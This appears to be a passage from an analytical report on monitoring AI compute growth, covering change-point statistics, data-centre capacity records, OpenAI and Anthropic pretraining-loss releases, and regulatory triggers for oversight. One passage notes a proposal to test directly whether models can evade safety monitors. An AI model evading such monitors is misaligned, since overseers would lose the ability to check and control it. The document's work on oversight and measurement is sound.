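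The final term, 0.0875, is the allowance, which makes the sum drift back to zero while growth is normal. The usual choice is half the change the observer wants to detect, in this case a doubling of quarterly growth from 0.175 to 0.35 OOM. An alarm sounds when *S* exceeds 0.75.

After such a doubling, the sum rises by 0.35 − 0.175 − 0.0875 = 0.0875 a quarter. Without noise, it would reach the alarm threshold of 0.75 after 8.6 quarters, so the alarm would sound in the ninth. With normal noise of 0.15 OOM a quarter, the alarm also takes about nine quarters on average. By then, frontier compute is nearly 1.6 OOM above the old trend, or 38 times the trend level.

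A jump of 1.5 OOM in one quarter raises the alarm immediately because it adds 1.41 to the sum. If the sum starts at zero, the smallest one-quarter jump that raises the alarm is 0.84 OOM. A jump of 0.5 OOM raises the sum from zero to only 0.41, and the sum returns to zero after five quarters of normal growth. To catch smaller jumps, an observer can run a second chart that adds up each model's distance from a fixed trend line, so that every model after the jump increases the total.

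The next table shows the trade between false alarms and delay for this chart, using a standard approximation for normal, independent noise.

| Alarm height (OOM) | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after growth doubles | Compute relative to old trend by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 13 years | 4.0 quarters | 5 times |
| 0.45 | 45 years | 5.7 quarters | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 490 years | 9.1 quarters | 39 times |

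A height of 0.75 is therefore very cautious if the noise is normal, but less so if the noise has heavy tails. If quarterly noise followed a *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.15, single surprising quarters alone would cause a false alarm about every 44 years.

The chart is also poor at detecting changes smaller than its allowance. If growth sped up from 5 to 8 times a year, the extra 0.05 OOM a quarter would be less than the allowance of 0.0875, and the alarm would take more than 30 years on average. A second chart with a smaller allowance would respond sooner, but it would raise more false alarms or need a higher limit.

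### Bayesian online change-point detection

The method in Adams and MacKay's *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) gives probabilities for how long ago the last change occurred, whereas a CUSUM chart gives only a yes or no. The Bayesian method tracks the run length *r*, the number of observations since that change. With each new observation, *r* either grows by one or returns to zero.

*Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) writes the update as a sum over all possible previous run lengths:

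P(*rₜ*, data so far) = Σ P(*rₜ* | *rₜ*₋₁) × P(*xₜ* | *rₜ*₋₁, data in that run) × P(*rₜ*₋₁, earlier data)

The first factor is the prior chance of a change. The second measures how well the data since the supposed last change predicted the new observation. The third is the result of the previous update. Dividing each product by the total over all run lengths turns it into a probability. To forecast the next value, the observer averages the predictions from every run length, weighted by those probabilities (*A Review of Changepoint Detection Models*, 2019).

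A simplified example uses the same growth rates as the CUSUM chart. Suppose the observer gives a change a 2.5% chance each quarter, or one every ten years on average, and knows that the new rate would be 0.35 OOM per quarter. Growth of exactly 0.35 OOM in a quarter is about twice as likely after a change as before one. If the observer starts out certain that nothing has changed, and growth is 0.35 OOM every quarter, the probability of a change passes 50% in the fifth quarter and 90% in the eighth. With a prior chance of 10% a quarter, it passes 50% in the third, but false alarms become more common. The full method would usually take longer because it has to estimate the new growth rate from the data.

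The assumed noise distribution affects the result even more than the prior does. If one model jumps 1.5 OOM above the trend and the noise is normal, that quarter's data are about 59,000 times as likely under doubled growth as under the old rate. The method would put the probability of faster growth above 99.9%, even though a single outlier would explain the data better. With heavy-tailed noise (three degrees of freedom), the ratio is only 1.6 and the probability stays at 4%. Compute monitoring therefore needs a version of the method that treats outliers separately. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) does this for deforestation, where the data are also noisy, and uses the same constant prior chance of a change.

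### Counting records

Record statistics use only the order of the observations. If residuals from a fixed trend line are independent and come from one distribution, the *n*th has a chance of 1/*n* of being the highest so far. The expected number of records among *n* residuals is then:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*

One test counts how often a new model exceeds the compute trend by more than any earlier model did. If deviations from the trend are independent and follow the same continuous distribution, 20 models will set an average of 3.6 such records, counting the first model as one. Seven or more records would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so a count that high suggests that compute is growing faster than the old trend. The calculation holds even if the distribution has a heavy tail.

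Ignoring the size of each record is also the method's main weakness. A model 1.5 OOM above the previous record counts the same as one 0.01 OOM above it, so a single outlier raises the count by only one. The outlier also makes later records harder to set, as the AlphaGo programs did. The method works best for checking whether growth has sped up when the assumptions about noise are not trusted. It needs residuals rather than raw compute, because raw compute grows several-fold a year and produces records even when nothing unusual is happening.

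### The record for the largest data centre

Records for single sites are a good test of these methods because outsiders can observe the sites directly. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a series that runs from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. The table adds two later records at Colossus 2.

| Date | Record site | H100-equivalents | Multiple of previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
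| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 | |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 1.3 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 2.0 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 1.5 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 1.2 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 1.3 |
| February 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 490,000 | 1.04 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 1.4 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | 1.1 |
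| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 1.5 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1.3 |

Whether one site is really larger than another depends on the error in both estimates. If each is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth with 80% probability, as Epoch AI reports for IT power, the standard deviation of each logarithm is ln 1.4 ÷ 1.28 = 0.26. The ratio of two independent estimates has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 0.37. To show a real difference at 95% confidence, the ratio must exceed:

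e^(1.96 × 0.37) ≈ 2.1

No step in the table is that large. Epoch AI assumes a smaller error, a factor of 1.3, for the computing capacity of record-setting sites, which lowers the threshold to about 1.8. Only the doubling at Colossus 1 exceeds it.

Disclosed chip counts reduce the error further. If a disclosed count is accurate to within 10% with 80% probability, the bar is about 1.2 between two disclosed sites and 1.7 between a disclosed site and one estimated to within a factor of 1.4. The doubling at Colossus 1 in February 2025 was almost certainly real, because its owner disclosed the chip count and comparing a site with itself at an earlier date cancels many shared errors.

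The June 2026 record rests on similar evidence. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes its chip counts from SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing, which describes two clusters of 110,000 processors and an expansion of at least 220,000 more. Epoch AI had to use cooling and power equipment to judge when the expansion was complete.

In June, Colossus 2 was 1.6 times as large as its main rival, New Carlisle, just short of the 1.7 threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 chips were running at New Carlisle in October 2025. This supports the estimate for the site's first seven buildings, but the estimates for later buildings are extrapolations. If the disclosure reduced the error in New Carlisle's estimate to a factor of 1.2, a ratio of 1.6 would be enough to pass.

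The trend is clear even though most individual steps aren't. From the first record to May 2026, capacity rose 9.5-fold, far above any of these bars. A line through the nine records gives growth of 3.3 times (0.51 OOM) a year. Even if every estimate had an independent error of a factor of 1.4, the standard error of that slope would be about 0.06 OOM a year, because errors in single sites mostly cancel over the series while the growth accumulates.

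Epoch AI tested the trend by randomly changing the capacity and opening date of every site, picking out the new records and refitting the line. In 1,000 simulations, growth ranged from 2.3 times a year at the 5th percentile to 5.1 at the 95th, or doubling times of ten and five months. The data therefore rule out a standstill but not a substantial change in growth rate.

Picking the largest estimate also biases the result upward, because a site is more likely to top the list if its estimate is too high. If five sites had the same true capacity and independent errors of a factor of 1.4, the highest estimate would typically be about 36% too large.

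### Late revisions

Meta's Prometheus is probably an example of that bias. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, updated in October 2026, gives the site 419,000 H100-equivalents in May, down from 760,000 in the June series. Satellite images had shown tent buildings that looked structurally complete, but Epoch AI now thinks they weren't yet operating. On the new figures, Prometheus never overtook New Carlisle, and neither of its records holds.

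This revision also affects whether Colossus 2 should have raised an alarm. In the June fit, the 90% prediction interval for mid-June had an upper limit of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2, at 1,112,000, was right at that limit. Without the two Prometheus records, the same method gives growth of 3.5 times a year and an upper limit of about 1.2 million, which puts Colossus 2 inside the interval. The estimate for Colossus 2 didn't change, but removing the Prometheus records shifted the trend and left fewer observations, which widened the interval.

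A revised estimate can also look like new construction. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* separates the two. On 28 October 2026, Epoch AI corrected its estimate for Stargate Abilene from 509,000 to 764,000 H100-equivalents. Four days later, new construction brought the site to 1,019,000. The totals alone show capacity doubling in less than a week, but half of the increase was a correction. On 6 November, Epoch AI cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 after changing its view of which chips the site used.

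Epoch AI's *Changelog* explains two revisions made in April 2026. Epoch AI had expected 600 MW to be operating at Abilene by 1 April, but moved that date to late May after a post by Oracle, which owns the site's chips, implied that only 200 MW was operating. It also lowered its figure for the planned size of Prometheus from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents after an industry expert explained that some of the buildings weren't for AI.

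An observer can guard against such errors by keeping a dated copy of every dataset and rerunning the alarm after each revision. The observer should judge a method's past performance on the figures available at the time, because a method tested on today's corrected data will look more reliable than it would have been in use.

### Missing data

Leading developers rarely publish their training compute, so the models most likely to be jumps are also among the most likely to be missing from the data. Leaving them out can hide a jump or make growth appear to slow. Widening a dataset's coverage has the opposite effect, making growth appear faster than it is. The share of world capacity in Epoch AI's data centre database rose from an estimated 26% at the end of March 2026 to 46% in early December, which would have multiplied the database's total by about 1.8 even if world capacity had not grown.

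Missing sites affect the record series less because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first. But Epoch AI thinks it has probably missed at least one record-setting site, perhaps outside the United States.

Partial information about a model is still useful. Epoch AI gives no compute figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro but considers it very likely that training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It thinks OpenAI's o4-mini probably took less than that. An ordinary regression leaves both models out. A censored regression includes them by scoring each possible trend line on the probability it gives to a value above or below the bound. For a lower bound *L* on the logarithmic scale and normal residuals with standard deviation *σ*, this probability is:

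P(compute above bound) = 1 − Φ((*L* − *a* − *bt*) ÷ *σ*)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A bound far below the trend, such as 10²⁵ FLOP for a 2025 flagship model, adds little information, while a statement that a run was the developer's largest ever could add much more.

### Dependence between models

Most of these calculations assume that errors are independent, but they often aren't. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, for example, assumes that Grok 4 had the same pretraining as Grok 3 and that reinforcement learning added between 10% and 100% to the pretraining compute. The middle of that range puts Grok 4's training compute at about 1.4 times Grok 3's, whatever Grok 3's true figure. The 40% rise between the two records therefore comes from these assumptions, and charting it as a measured change would count the same evidence twice.

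Residuals are also likely to be correlated across developers. If the correlation is *ρ*, then *n* models give about as much information about the average level as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, a year's 15 frontier models give about as much information as three independent ones. Fifteen models all slightly above the trend are therefore weaker evidence of a step than they appear, because a single cause, such as a new generation of chips or a common mistake in the estimates, might account for all of them.

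An ordinary bootstrap draws models one at a time, as if they were independent, so it ignores correlation among models from the same developer or period. Resampling all the models from one developer or period together usually gives wider intervals that better reflect the uncertainty. Epoch AI partly adopted this approach in its 2026 study of capabilities, when it tested daily data by dropping continuous blocks.

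### Watching many series

An analyst who monitors enough series will eventually get a false alarm. Epoch AI's database covered 99 data centres in its latest count. If the analyst tested each for an unexpected jump at the 5% significance level, about five would trigger false alarms.

Running many CUSUM charts also makes false alarms more frequent. One chart with a height of 0.45 OOM gives a false alarm about every 45 years, but a set of 20 independent charts gives one about every two years and three months. To get the whole set back to one false alarm in 45 years, the observer must raise the height of each chart to 0.83 OOM. The average delay in detecting that growth has doubled then rises from 5.7 quarters to 10.

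Choosing among methods after seeing the data creates the same danger but is harder to notice. Eight curves, four measures and four ways of preparing the data give 128 possible fits, and an analyst could probably find one that supports whichever answer they want. Two good defences are to choose the main forecasting horizon in advance, as Epoch AI did, and to report whether the conclusion holds under the other choices.

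The sensible approach for compute is to choose one or two main series in advance, such as frontier training compute and the capacity of the largest site, and give them most of the allowance for false alarms. An alarm in any other series should prompt a check of its data before anyone treats it as a jump. Agreement between series is useful evidence only if their errors have different sources. Chip sales and satellite images nearly meet this condition, but estimates of one site's power and computing capacity often rely on the same chip count.

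## Effective compute and jumps that raw compute misses

A developer can get a much stronger model without a larger run by finding a better way to train. Analysts allow for this with effective compute, the amount of training compute that an older method would have needed for the same result:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

The efficiency gain is relative to a reference method, such as the best one available in a given year. A threefold gain raises effective compute by 0.48 OOM, as much as a run three times as large would, but without using more FLOP or electricity.

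### Deriving it from a scaling law

A scaling law relates training compute, *C*, to pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. A common form is:

loss = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

*E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model can predict text perfectly. Analysts find *E*, *A* and *α* by fitting the curve to a series of runs that all use the reference method. When a newer method reaches a certain loss, solving the same equation for *C* gives its effective compute:

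effective compute = (*A* ÷ (loss − *E*))^(1/*α*)

Suppose *E* is 0.6, *α* is 0.1, and the reference method reaches a loss of 0.900 with 10²⁶ FLOP. The part of the loss that compute can reduce is then 0.300. Tripling the compute multiplies that part by 3^(−0.1), or 0.896, so the loss falls to 0.869. If another developer reaches 0.869 with the same 10²⁶ FLOP, its effective compute is 3×10²⁶ FLOP and its efficiency gain is 3.

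Because *α* is small, a small error in the loss produces a large error in the estimate of effective compute. If the second developer's true loss were 0.859, its effective compute would be nearly 50% higher than estimated.

An algorithm's efficiency gain can also depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model at 10²⁰ FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. Small test runs could therefore badly understate the gain at the frontier. Davidson guesses that AI companies remeasure their progress every few months, which would keep this error small in their own figures.

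### How fast efficiency improves

Epoch AI's median estimate, used earlier to calculate the best length of a run, is that algorithms improve threefold each year, with sixfold at the top of its range. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) implies a lower figure. Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

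That experiment probably misses much of the progress at the frontier. Its largest runs were ten million times smaller than a 10²⁶ FLOP run, and it left out reinforcement learning. Patel and Han also argue that the main value of better model designs was to keep very large runs stable and affordable, which a small run can't show. But they suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, so the 12-fold gain may not hold for them.

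The table combines each rate with fivefold yearly growth in training compute.

| Efficiency gain per year | OOM per year | Growth in effective compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9× (small-scale experiment) | 0.27 | 9× |
| 3× (Epoch AI's median) | 0.48 | 15× |
| 6× (top of Epoch AI's range) | 0.78 | 30× |

These are averages over several years, and a single developer's gains can come all at once. For example, Epoch AI attributes a roughly tenfold saving in pretraining to reinforcement learning, which equals about two years of ordinary progress at threefold a year.

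### OpenAI's loss data

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released figures that developers normally keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the log-perplexity of the company's base models on code from OpenAI's codebase that the models had not trained on. Base models have finished pretraining but not reinforcement learning.

Log-perplexity is the same quantity as pretraining loss. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These values mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the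 correct next token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40% and the later model about 47%.

Most of the early improvement in loss came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

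*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra and Denain (2026), fitted two line segments to the series of 13 models and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excluded OpenAI's newest model, which the company had not released.

The ratio is less certain than the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's full range as four to ten times, depending on how the analyst fits the trend. The range is wide because the earlier slope is close to zero. If that slope were 0.04 a year instead of 0.022, the ratio would drop from seven to four.

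### What a scaling law would have predicted

If effective compute grows at a steady continuous rate *g*, the scaling law gives the speed at which loss falls:

fall in loss per year = *α* × *g* × (loss − *E*)

The last term shrinks as the model improves, so steady growth in effective compute makes loss fall more and more slowly. For loss to fall seven times as fast with *α* and *E* unchanged, effective compute would have to grow at least seven times as fast on a logarithmic scale. A developer whose effective compute had been growing 15-fold a year would have to raise it about 200-million-fold a year, which is impossible. Either OpenAI's pretraining had grown much more slowly than 15-fold a year before 2026, or something that the law holds constant had changed, such as the share of code in the training data.

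GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of how much raw compute could lower loss. It reached a loss of about 0.876 with 10 to 19 times GPT-4's compute, based on two estimates. If each further OOM of compute lowered loss by as much as it did between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, a model would need between 4×10²⁸ and 3×10²⁹ FLOP to get below 0.8, as OpenAI's best models have. Even the lower figure is over ten times the highest estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and about as much as OpenAI's entire estimated capacity could complete in 100 days from early December. This extrapolates from only two models, and GPT-4.5 may have been an unusually inefficient run, but larger runs alone almost certainly don't explain the fall in loss below 0.8.

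Part of the break could come from how OpenAI measured loss. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts Ord's explanation but points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to cut text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Without a correction, the switch would have hidden some of the progress before 2026 and made the break look sharper than it was.

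Ord also objects that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on a code test without making them better in general. Evidence from other models suggests this matters little. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested the base models behind 19 reasoning models with public weights on code, web pages and a mixture of other text. The three sets of results correlated strongly. But the sudden fall was in OpenAI's models, and these came from other developers.

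Publishing each model's training compute would resolve much of this uncertainty. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lay on the old curve of loss against compute, it would mean OpenAI had simply trained much larger models. If they lay well below it, the difference would measure the gain from better methods and data.

### A backlog released at once

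METR's break may have a more ordinary cause than AI starting to speed up its own development. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, which dates from around March 2026, close to the break, as two years of research coming to fruition together. In the meantime, OpenAI had also built up far more chips than its pretraining runs were using.

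On this account, OpenAI solved its technical problems, applied two years of research by humans, and then trained a few progressively larger models on the waiting hardware. gw puts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is enough for a large run of three to four months. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

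Stored-up efficiency gains could just barely produce an extreme jump. Two years of gains at threefold a year give a factor of 9, or 0.95 OOM, nearly the minimum suggested earlier for such a jump. Multiplying the highest estimate for GPT-6 Astra by 9 gives 3×10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute, close to the lower requirement calculated from GPT-4.5. With the less favourable figures, about 10²⁷ FLOP for the run and a requirement of 3×10²⁹, effective compute is too low by a factor of about 30, even after the efficiency gains.

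Nine months of data can't show whether research has truly sped up, which would raise the growth rate, or whether a backlog was released, which would cause a one-time jump. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, a model would reach that range in five or six months at the rate since February, or in 12 to 16 months at the average rate since GPT-3.5, about 0.06 a year. The average is the better guide if the recent fall was mostly catching up. OpenAI's unreleased November model continued the fall, so any backlog had not yet run out.

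### Capability indices show no matching break

A sudden improvement in base models should also show up in tests of what finished models can do, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's ECI nor METR's index, the MCI, has a break in its trend at the corresponding time. On 5 December, METR published a research note on the discrepancy by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich.

The note's proposed explanation is that models also differ in how well they use a long output. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so scores can rise while the base model barely changes. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from using long outputs better while loss was flat, and more from pretraining once loss began to fall, which would have kept the total pace about the same. This explanation is a hypothesis, and METR describes such notes as unfinished and less thoroughly reviewed than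 its reports.

OpenAI's earlier models fit the hypothesis well. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures in the next table, which come from Anthropic's reply to OpenAI. The scores are on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
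| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Combining developers in one index can also hide breaks. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that has continued into 2026, separates the ECI by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled once, in late 2025. To nostalgebraist, this looks like the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning reaching the two companies at different times. Neither doubling coincides with the break in OpenAI's loss.

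### Why two companies' losses aren't comparable

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December alongside *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article by its chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). The curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model has a much lower loss than earlier ones and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That contrast supports the view that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled.

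Only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, because each company uses its own test text and tokenizer. Some text is easier to predict, and the tokenizer affects the loss even when two models predict equally well. Suppose the negative log probabilities for a passage add up to 800 under both models. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, the first model has a loss of 0.80 per token and the second 1.00.

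Dividing the loss by the number of characters or bytes would remove its dependence on the tokenizer, and Ivanov used a measure of loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Comparing models also requires a shared test set that no company has trained on. Even then, a developer could manipulate the result. In Ivanov's example, a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite loss on any text containing one, however capable it was otherwise.

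### Limits based on loss

Pachocki released the data to support a proposal that each developer adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models to an agreed standard. Loss has an advantage over compute because it improves with better methods as well as with larger runs. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, prefers loss to compute alone for that reason.

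Kaplan supports sharing loss data and calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a limit based on loss would miss everything that reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan thinks a low loss implies at least a certain level of ability but sets no upper bound on it. For example, a limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

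A cap could also give developers a reason to pretrain smaller models and push reinforcement learning harder, which may be less safe. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. As soon as the limit rose, they could apply all of those methods at once, much as OpenAI may have done in 2026, so the limit might help cause the kind of jump it was meant to prevent.

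Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. Among the 19 open models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability scores at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year. The frontier of open reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year, so progress outside pretraining was 52% as fast as overall progress (95% interval 35% to 75%). A cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, because these developers were free to improve pretraining and so had less reason to focus on other improvements than developers under a cap would. Ivanov notes that halving the speed might still be worthwhile.

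According to Faisal, Kaplan's alternative adds three measures: a capability score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki's limits would also draw on measurements other than loss, so the two positions are closer than the argument suggests. The capability score is the most important addition because it would catch a model like o3. However, it is available later than loss, which a developer can measure during pretraining.

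### What compute and energy would have shown

An observer who followed only compute and energy in 2026 would have seen no sign of the break in OpenAI's loss. GPT-6 Astra was half an OOM below the trend from Grok 4, and the capacity and power of the largest sites grew at roughly their usual rates. The observer would reasonably have concluded that growth at the frontier had slowed, even though OpenAI's base models were improving several times as fast as before. Outsiders learned of the speedup from OpenAI itself, about nine months after it began.

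Anthropic's models would have been even less conspicuous. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says that Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train most of that year's Claude models. In explaining this, co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much. He still considers compute essential to research and development, so a developer's total capacity remains informative even when the size of its final runs is not.

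A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 20,000 H100s for 100 days at 30% utilisation. It draws 27 MW and uses 65 GWh, a fifth of the energy estimated for Grok 4, and would occupy just over 1% of Colossus 2. The small size of such a run worries backslashN, because some proposals for international agreements assume that inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. One of them, Plan A, would even let developers publish their algorithms on that assumption. After another year in which efficiency triples, a developer could get the same result from about 6,500 H100s drawing 9 MW, which is below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite images to reveal a data centre.

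## Triggers for oversight

A regulator can't examine every new model closely, so it needs a trigger, which is a measurable condition that identifies the models to ask about. Meeting that condition creates a duty, such as notifying the regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The choice of what to measure largely determines which jumps the regulator learns about, and how early.

### Five kinds of trigger

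The fourfold limits and the site size in this table are examples, chosen to make the designs comparable.

| Trigger | Rule | Earliest it can fire | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | A run uses more than a set number of FLOP | Before training | The developer and its cloud provider; outsiders roughly, after release |
| Frontier-relative threshold | A run uses at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model so far | Before training | Anyone who knows both figures |
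| Growth | A run uses at least 4 times as much compute as the developer's last assessed model | Before training | The developer; outsiders, with two estimates |
| Effective compute | A model does as well as the last assessed model would have with at least 4 times the compute | During pretraining | The developer only |
| Site size | One site has at least 100,000 H100-equivalents | During construction | The owner and outsiders |

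Regulation has relied mainly on fixed compute thresholds: 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ FLOP in a US executive order that has since been repealed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes practical advantages of such thresholds. A developer can estimate a run's compute before it begins, and a cloud provider can confirm the amount without revealing the developer's methods.

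Under the frontier-relative threshold Kumar and Manning describe, the regulator would note the size of the largest existing model at the start of each three-month period. The duty would then apply to any model trained in that period that is at least a tenth of that size. Many frontier runs last longer than three months, so the regulator would also have to decide which period's threshold applies. A harder problem is that the size of the largest model is often unknown. Based on Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's list, the threshold would be 5×10²⁵ FLOP. If GPT-6 Astra used 3.5×10²⁷ FLOP, the top of its estimated range, the threshold would be seven times higher.

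A growth trigger should compare each run with the last model that evaluators assessed, not the last one the developer trained. Otherwise a developer could increase its compute 3.9-fold three times in a row, reaching 59 times the original amount, without setting off the trigger. The trigger also needs a minimum size, or it would cover every start-up that moves from a tiny model to a small one.

The US order also contained a site trigger. Heim and Koessler note that it required reports on computing clusters above a certain speed, and that such a rule covers hardware that may serve users instead of training models.

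### Three test cases

Suppose the largest model so far used 10²⁷ FLOP, and three developers each train a new one:

- A leader goes from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.
- A small developer goes from 5×10²⁴ to 5×10²⁵ FLOP.
- A third developer uses 8×10²⁵ FLOP, as it did last time, but with methods ten times as efficient.

At 30% utilisation for 100 days, these runs need about 1.9 million, 10,000 and 16,000 H100s.

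| Trigger | Leader | Small developer | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes, as for its last model | Yes | Yes, as for its last model |
| Fixed, 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes, as for its last model | No | No |
| Frontier-relative | Yes, as for its last model | No | No |
| Fourfold growth | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fourfold effective compute | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the gain comes in pretraining |
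| Site size | Yes, unless many smaller sites share the run | No | No |

Fixed and frontier-relative thresholds are based on a model's size rather than on how much has changed. The leading developer would have to notify the regulator even if it repeated its last run exactly, so a notification alone would not show whether there was a jump. Requiring the developer to state the planned compute would solve this with little extra effort.

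A less obvious weakness of the frontier-relative rule is that the limit rises from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP once the leader's model exists. A rival planning a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP is then no longer subject to oversight, probably just as it is hurrying to catch up.

Whether the small developer deserves attention depends on how efficient its training methods are. 5×10²⁵ FLOP could be enough to train a very strong model with methods as efficient as Anthropic's in 2026, but would produce a much weaker one with older methods.

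The site trigger gives the earliest but least specific warning about the leader. It fires once, when the site passes the limit, and does not fire again for later runs. In the other two cases, the developers might rent chips at a large site, but the regulator would learn nothing new because it would already know about that site.

The leader's run also shows that tenfold growth isn't necessarily an extreme jump. If the run finished in mid-March 2027, it would be only 0.1 OOM above the trend from Grok 4 and about 0.6 OOM above the trend from GPT-6 Astra.

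### How many models each threshold would cover

A trigger is useful only if the regulator has enough staff to respond to it. Kumar and Manning project the world's AI compute and divide it among models to forecast how many models different thresholds would cover.

They give a historical growth rate of 6.3 times a year a weight of one quarter, and a more cautious forecast of 3.4 times a weight of three quarters, which makes 4.1 times a year. They assume that training released models takes 40% of all AI compute in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in the two years after that. The largest run takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. A pattern they found in data from 2017 to 2023 sets how much goes to models of each size:

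share of compute used by models up to size *m* = (*m* ÷ size of largest model)^*k*

The simulation draws *k* from between 0.9 and 1.1. At *k* = 1, models within one order of magnitude of the largest receive 90% of the compute, and those in the next order of magnitude down receive 9%. The simulation picks random model sizes within each band until the band's compute runs out, then counts the models above each threshold. The table gives the medians of 1,000 simulations, with 90% intervals.

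| Models counted | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, total so far | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
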